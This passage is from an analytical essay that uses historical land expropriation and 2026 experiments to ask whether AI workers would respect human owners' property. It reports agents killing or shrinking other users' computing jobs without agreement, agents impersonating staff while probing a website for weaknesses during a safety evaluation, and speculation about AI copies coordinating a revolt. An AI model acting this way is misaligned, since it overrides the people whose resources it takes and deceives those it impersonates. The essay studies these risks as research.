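But those landowners also commanded the force that protected them. Medieval lords fought as heavy cavalry. Later, English country gentlemen led the militia and served as the local judges who tried poachers and rioters. When the Black Death made labour scarce, employers in Parliament capped wages. In much of eastern Europe, the law forbade peasants to leave the estate. When German peasants rose in 1525, the princes' armies killed perhaps 100,000 of them. Peasant rebels lived in scattered villages, mostly could not read and had to go home for the harvest. AI workers, by contrast, could confer instantly across a continent, and many would be copies with the same aims.

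Rulers who left the fighting to others risked being overthrown by their own soldiers. The sultans of Egypt bought boys abroad and trained them as slave soldiers, called Mamluks, who became excellent fighters. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. Human owners who relied on AI police would be in a position closer to that of the sultans than to that of the English gentry.

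Systems of rent have also outlasted the landlords who benefited from them. After the Norman conquest of England in 1066, William I gave the land to his followers, and twenty years later English landowners held only about 5 percent of it. Farmers kept paying rent, but to Normans. An economy of AI workers could likewise keep landownership, courts and rent for thousands of subjective years while other AIs replaced the human landlords. The survival of a property system is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that any particular owners will keep their property.

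### English landowners in an industrial economy

Millidge uses landed aristocrats as a warning because the English aristocracy declined mostly peacefully. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same comparison in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as Duvenaud understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

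This is about right for farm rents. They fell from about 7 percent of domestic income in the early 1850s to 2 percent by the First World War, according to *Agriculture, 1860–1914* (2008), a chapter of an economic history of Britain. British output grew about three and a half times over the same period, so the rents could buy roughly as much at the end as at the start. In the earlier leakage arithmetic, farm rents lost about half their share with each doubling of the economy, which is the rate at which wealth stops growing.

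*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses probate records, which show what people owned when they died, to trace the wealth of hereditary peers. Their wealth began to fall only after the First World War and was not linked to farmland prices. Farmland lost well over half its value in the late nineteenth century while the peers stayed rich, so many of them had probably put money into shares and business by then.

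According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, peers' average wealth fell from more than £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century to about £5 million later. Other rich people's wealth fell too. Parliament doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40 percent just after the First World War and had raised it to 80 percent by 1950. Some of the apparent loss reflects tax avoidance, because gifts and family trusts do not appear in probate records. Even so, the timing suggests that industrialization mainly reduced the aristocrats' share of the economy, and that war and taxes then took much of their actual wealth. Millidge's argument covers only the loss of share, which the evidence supports, though the share held by owners who diversified fell much more slowly than that of farm rents.

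The comparison is weaker in the long run, because land would become scarcer in a Malthusian economy. English farm rents fell because railways and steamships brought in cheap grain from the American prairies, so English land was no longer scarce. The aristocracy of 1880 is therefore a reasonable guide to the early years, when new kinds of capital are growing fastest, and the landlords of 1600 or 1800 are a better guide to the crowded years that follow. A human family would have to own the new industries first and land later, and judge correctly when to switch.

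Family wealth in England has lasted surprisingly well. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins traced 21,618 people with rare surnames, which let them follow families for five generations. Between individual fathers and children, an advantage in wealth, measured in logarithms, shrank by about half. But much of a person's wealth is luck that children do not inherit. Averaging over everyone who shares a surname removes most of that luck, and by this measure the rich groups kept 70 to 75 percent of their advantage each generation. At 75 percent, a family with 100 times the typical wealth would still have about three times the typical wealth five generations later. The surnames that were richest in 1858–87 were still significantly richer than average in 1999–2012, despite two world wars and very high inheritance taxes.

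Heirs of those families could also become bankers or lawyers, or marry people who had. Humans who could no longer earn a meaningful income would not be able to rebuild a lost fortune in these ways.

### Irish landlords, bought out with other people's money

In 1870 fewer than a thousand families owned half of Ireland. Most farmers were their tenants, and many of the landlords had a different religion and lived elsewhere. In 1879, after bad harvests, tenants began to withhold rent together and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Shunning of this kind became known as boycotting, after Charles Boycott, a land agent who was one of the tenants' targets.

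Parliament gave way in stages. From 1881, special courts set rents. They cut rents by about a fifth at first, and by about another fifth at the next review fifteen years later, so a landlord who had collected £100 collected about £64 after both cuts. Farm prices had also fallen, so not all of the reduction was confiscation, but the landlords had lost the right to set their own rents.

Then the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms. Under the Wyndham Act of 1903, a tenant repaid 3.25 percent of the price each year for 68.5 years, and the Treasury gave the landlord a bonus of 12 percent. Suppose a tenant paying £100 a year in rent agreed to repay £80 a year instead. That would cover a loan of about £2,460, and with the bonus the landlord would receive about £2,760. Invested at 3.5 percent, this would earn about £96 a year, with no rent to collect. Tenant and landlord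 could both benefit because the state borrowed cheaply and taxpayers covered the bonus. By 1914 about three quarters of Irish farmers had bought their land or were buying it.

The landlords got these terms because the tenants were a majority in Ireland but not in the United Kingdom, whose Parliament included many landowners and badly wanted peace. Human owners would need a similar backer with a great deal of money and some sympathy for them, and rich AI owners might at least have the money.

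The British Treasury, which had lent Irish farmers the money to buy out their landlords, did less well than the landlords. In 1932 the government of the new Irish state stopped passing the farmers' repayments on to London. Britain put tariffs on Irish cattle, and in 1938 it accepted £10 million to settle a claim of about £100 million. The debts were legal, but once the borrowers had their own government, Britain never received most of what it was still owed. Hanson expects humans to live partly on loans to ems, which would put them in the Treasury's position.

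### Japanese landlords, paid in yen

Before the Second World War, Japanese tenants often gave their landlords about half of the rice crop. In 1946, under American occupation, Japan passed a law that made absentee landlords sell all their farmland to the government. Landlords who lived in the village could keep only about one hectare of rented land in most of the country. The government resold the land to the tenants, and within four years the rented share of farmland fell from about 46 percent to about 10 percent.

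The landlords received compensation, but the government had fixed the price in yen and paid much of it in long-term bonds. Wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949, so 1,000 yen received for a field in 1949 bought only what 17 yen had bought four years earlier. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the compensation was just. A one-off tax in 1946 also took up to 90 percent of the largest fortunes, so owning other assets would not have protected the richest families.

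Japan's landlords had lived under courts and contracts for decades, and the postwar land reform ruined them without abolishing either. They lost their land because Japan's army had just been defeated and the occupiers, who had no family ties to them, thought land reform would make Japan more democratic and less open to communism. The reform benefited nearly everyone else, and hardly any Japanese owners of houses or shops concluded that their property would be taken next. This counts against the hope that taking one group's property always frightens all other owners.

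Fast growth could do to humans what inflation did to these landlords. Suppose a legislature of AI workers bought out human landowners at last year's prices, in an economy that doubled every month. If the price of land had kept pace with output, the owners would receive about one four-thousandth of their land's current value, even with stable money and an honest court.

### Pensioners

Hanson relies on the example of today's pensioners, who do no paid work but still get paid. One reason is that they vote. In the 2020 American presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over turned out, compared with about half of those under 25. Another reason is that many workers would have to support their parents if pensions stopped.

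Human owners could not rely on votes or family ties among AI workers, so they would have to depend on general respect for contracts and savings. Pensioners' experience suggests that this respect protects them less than their votes do. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth nearly $30 billion. Two years later, Hungary's government pressed about three million people to hand over theirs by threatening their future state pensions. Both governments promised to pay state pensions instead, so the savers lost their property but kept a claim to an income. Politicians who needed pensioners' votes had much more reason to protect the monthly payments than the savers' ownership of the funds.

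British pensioners who move abroad offer a rough test of what happens when people leave the community that pays them. Britain raises its state pension every year for people who live there, but not for most of those who retire to Canada or Australia, even if they paid the same contributions. In 2025 someone who had retired to Canada in 2000 on a full basic pension received £67.50 a week, while a former colleague who had stayed in Britain received £176.45. Britons who retire to the United States do get the yearly increase, because a treaty requires it. Retirees with frozen pensions still have British relatives, and some can vote in British elections, but few politicians lose a seat over them. Humans living far from the em cities, as in Hanson's scenario, would be at least as easy to forget.

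## Experiments and observations: present AI systems under scarcity and inequality

Companies already run many copies of the same AI model, so economists can measure what a copy costs and how fast the number of copies grows. Researchers have also begun to test how AI workers treat one another when resources are scarce.

### What an hour of AI work costs

In September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An agent is one running session of a model that can use tools and exchange messages with other sessions. The agents found a solution in about 88 hours, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

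The amount of text the agents produced gives a rough hourly price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI reported about 130 billion tokens of output for this problem, and 300 billion for everything it attempted at the time. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so 130 billion would cost $6.5 million. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, that comes to about $7.40 an hour each.

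At this rate, an agent that never stopped would cost about $65,000 a year and work as many hours as four full-time employees, or roughly $15,000 for each employee's hours. The running cost is probably lower, since OpenAI's price presumably includes a profit. The estimate also uses the price of a weaker model than the one that solved the problem.

The cost of having AI do work of a fixed difficulty is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) puts this at six times the pace at which computing power gets cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling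 Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) cites a more extreme example, in which the cost of answering a hard science question fell 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold over that time, so the example is not typical.

Other measures of price fall more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half in a year, while the posted price of an individual model fell by only about 10 percent. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write much longer reasoning before answering.

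Roodman's measure is the most relevant to the Malthusian argument, since an employer will use the cheapest worker that can do the job. In Hanson's 2001 model, wages fell with computer prices by 35 percent a year. At Roodman's rate, a job that paid $30,000 when AI first matched humans at it would pay about $2,300 after one year and less than $180 after two. This assumes that a test score is a good stand-in for doing a job. Zhu's figures give some reason to doubt that. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the training data changes the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a full estimate of only 0.73.

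### How many copies can run at once

Nobody publishes a count of AI workers, but the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated this limit from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship between 2025 and 2027, because a shortage of this memory is holding back the production of AI chips. They calculated how many chips the memory would be enough for and how many agents each chip could run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run between 33 and 171 million of the most capable agents at once. Working day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

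Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity doubles every five and a half months. The workforce in Hanson's model grows by only about 80 percent a year. Capacity can grow this quickly because investors are moving money into AI from the rest of the economy, and growth will have to slow once there is less left to move. Computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4 percent of American output in early 2026, double its earlier share, and Epoch AI estimates worldwide investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

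For now, customers want more memory chips than factories can make. Slow construction of data centres, which also need power, could delay the use of some new chips. But the supply of memory, unlike that of land, can grow, so this shortage can end.

Demand may become the limit instead. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the projected computing power would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at today's prices. Even if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either customers must find far more work for agents, or prices must fall. In a glut, owners who had already paid for their chips might rent out agents for little more than the cost of electricity, which is less than the full running cost.

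The quality of AI work also limits demand for it. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six AI models real tasks from its office. None of them, including the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, met its standard for an employee. AI workers are therefore not yet the perfect substitutes for people assumed in the bleakest growth models.

### Who collects the earnings

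All of these are owned AI workers. Customers pay a developer, and the developer passes much of the money to the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Chip designers profit especially from the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of what Nvidia earns in the United States.

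Customers gain whenever AI's work is worth more to them than they pay for it. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Some of the customers' gain is therefore money that other people used to earn.

AI workers currently receive only their upkeep, so leakage is zero. No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent application could not name an AI system as the inventor, because the law requires an inventor to be a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

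AI agents may be able to get around this. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, so an agent with a key controls money that legally belongs to somebody else. Some American legal scholars have argued that a founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Others doubt that courts would accept such a company. If courts did, an AI worker could own its hardware through the company, and leakage could begin without any new law.

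### Agents with too little to share

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents work for different people who share a scarce resource. In one of its four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each researcher has an agent, which learns how much that researcher's jobs matter. The agents can message one another and can start, shrink or kill any job, including other people's. For comparison, a single agent serves all the researchers. The score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

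| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

These are averages over up to 25 scenarios, most of which the experimenters ran 20 times. Much of the loss came from inaction. As groups grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

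Some agents also took resources from others. Those running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank others' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether the others had agreed, and the work came out of an Anthropic fellowship, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a different judge. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario. That doesn't prove takeovers help, because busier agents may both interfere more and finish more.

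These groups were easy to improve. Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In a simulated clinic, where separate agents tried to find urgent appointments for their patients, a few extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the single agent. If poor coordination among AI workers protects human owners today, a lead agent or a few extra instructions could remove that protection.

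Copies also have particular difficulty dividing up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put agents in groups of nine, and each agent chose which service to send a request to. With the right mix of choices, eight of the nine could succeed. On each of five models, groups left capacity unused even after the agents had seen evidence that it had increased. In two of the models, results changed markedly when each agent in a group received a different number instead of all nine receiving the same one, although the overall set of numbers was unchanged. Copies that see the same thing tend to do the same thing, which helps them in a vote but hinders them when they need to make different choices. A clan planning a revolt would have to solve this problem, though it could easily generate random numbers to vary its members' choices.

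### Fish, laws and expulsion

Most experiments on shared resources build on GovSim, a simulation from 2024. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five agents running on the same model harvest a common stock each month, and what they leave grows back. They can safely take only as much as will grow back. For example, if the fish in a lake doubled every month up to a maximum of 100, the five could take 50 from a full lake, or 10 each. Only a small fraction of models kept the stock going. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to cooperate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

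*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a newer version of the game that comes closer to the question of expropriation. Five agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs, and vote on them. A law can punish excessive catches, move resources from one agent to another, or expel a member. The lake can barely keep all five alive in one setting, and cannot in a harsher one. The agents readily drafted laws to expel a member, including some that would have saved the rest, but almost never passed them. Experimenters could also make agents more or less willing to sacrifice themselves or others.

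This is mildly encouraging for anyone who would have to rely on the restraint of poor voters. But each possible victim was a fellow agent in the same situation with its own vote, whereas human owners might be rich outsiders whose land could support many more workers.

Simulated societies are more elaborate but harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) described one set in which ten agents lived under scarcity in a virtual town with a police station, a town hall and laws against theft, property destruction and deception. The society running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable. However, because the agents influence one another, a single early quarrel could change the rest of a run, so many runs of each model would be needed to attribute the stability to the model itself. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit in which most of the group effects reported in such societies disappeared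 or reversed once researchers added proper controls.

### Drudgery, pay and generosity

Imas and his collaborators tested whether bad working conditions change the political views that AI agents express. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, on Imas's Substack, covers 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent played "Worker C" on a team of four and summarized a technical document. Half had their work accepted quickly, while the others had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong.

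The experimenters varied three other things independently. They told some agents that everyone earned the same, and others that pay was unequal because of performance, a coin toss or a bias towards a human-operated system. The manager was either respectful or curt. They told half the agents that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". All the agents then filled in a survey on politics.

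Pointless revision made the agents doubt the system's legitimacy more, but only by 2 to 5 percent of the survey's seven-point scale. The effect was largest, at 0.6 of a standard deviation, for Sonnet 4.5, which was also the only model to become noticeably more favourable to redistribution and trade unions. Unequal pay had no large effect. These results are surprising given the median-voter models, in which the income gap matters rather than the nature of the work.

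In a smaller follow-up, agents each wrote a note for a future copy of themselves. New agents that received notes from overworked agents expressed more radical views on average, even though their own work was easy. Letting a company's agents keep notes could therefore change their views without any retraining.

Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Futurism that whatever is going on is "happening at more of a role-playing level". Human writing contains many complaints from exploited workers, and a model given a similar story may continue it with similar complaints. Some agents also identified their situation as a study in what they wrote. The survey recorded what agents wrote, but the experimenters have not yet tested whether overworked agents shirk, sabotage or steal.

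AI agents look generous in dictator games, where one player splits a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found a general tendency towards equal splits, which is more than people usually give. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen kept more for itself. Longer background instructions made several models even more generous, so a company could change how its AI workers share by editing their instructions.

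AI agents may direct this generosity towards their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them allocate points for ten rounds. Twelve models favoured their own group. When agents could keep points for themselves, the bias shrank in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. Experience had a larger effect in that version, and the effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off. If an arbitrary group name can produce some favouritism, the difference between AIs and humans could produce more, though this game had no human players.

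### Stakes that exist only in the instructions

In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated workers have wages and monthly living costs, and their instructions warn that running out of money "means you cannot survive". Nothing happens to the model if a worker goes broke. Similarly, points in an allocation game can't be exchanged for anything, and the threat of shutdown in the overwork experiment was part of a fictional scenario. Even when the models act out scarcity convincingly, their behavior is poor evidence of what they would do if they faced it themselves.

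In October 2026, during an outside company's safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Present agents can thus disregard a stranger's property while carrying out a task. However, the agents had nothing of their own to gain, and there were only three such events, too few to show how often agents behave this way.

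No agent in any of these experiments owned itself, paid for its own hardware, had to pay rent to a human landowner, or could use its savings to buy a copy of itself. The results are therefore almost no evidence about whether self-owning AI workers at subsistence would respect human property. They are better evidence about owned AI workers in the next few years, which will act for employers under similar instructions.

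### What developers train and what customers buy

The differences between models probably come mostly from training. Opus 5 agents never killed another user's job, which is presumably what Anthropic wanted. A developer can change such habits in the next version. Good behaviour in 2026 therefore reflects what developers currently want and can achieve, whereas selection at subsistence would favour whatever behaviour pays for more copies.

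The closest test of that kind of selection is still the simulated market in which accuracy collapsed because customers paid for the length of answers. *Worse Together* suggests how a similar pressure might arise over property. A researcher who wants results by morning might prefer an agent that clears other people's jobs out of the way. The laboratory that funds the whole budget would want to ban such agents, unless it cared only about total output and found that takeovers increased it.
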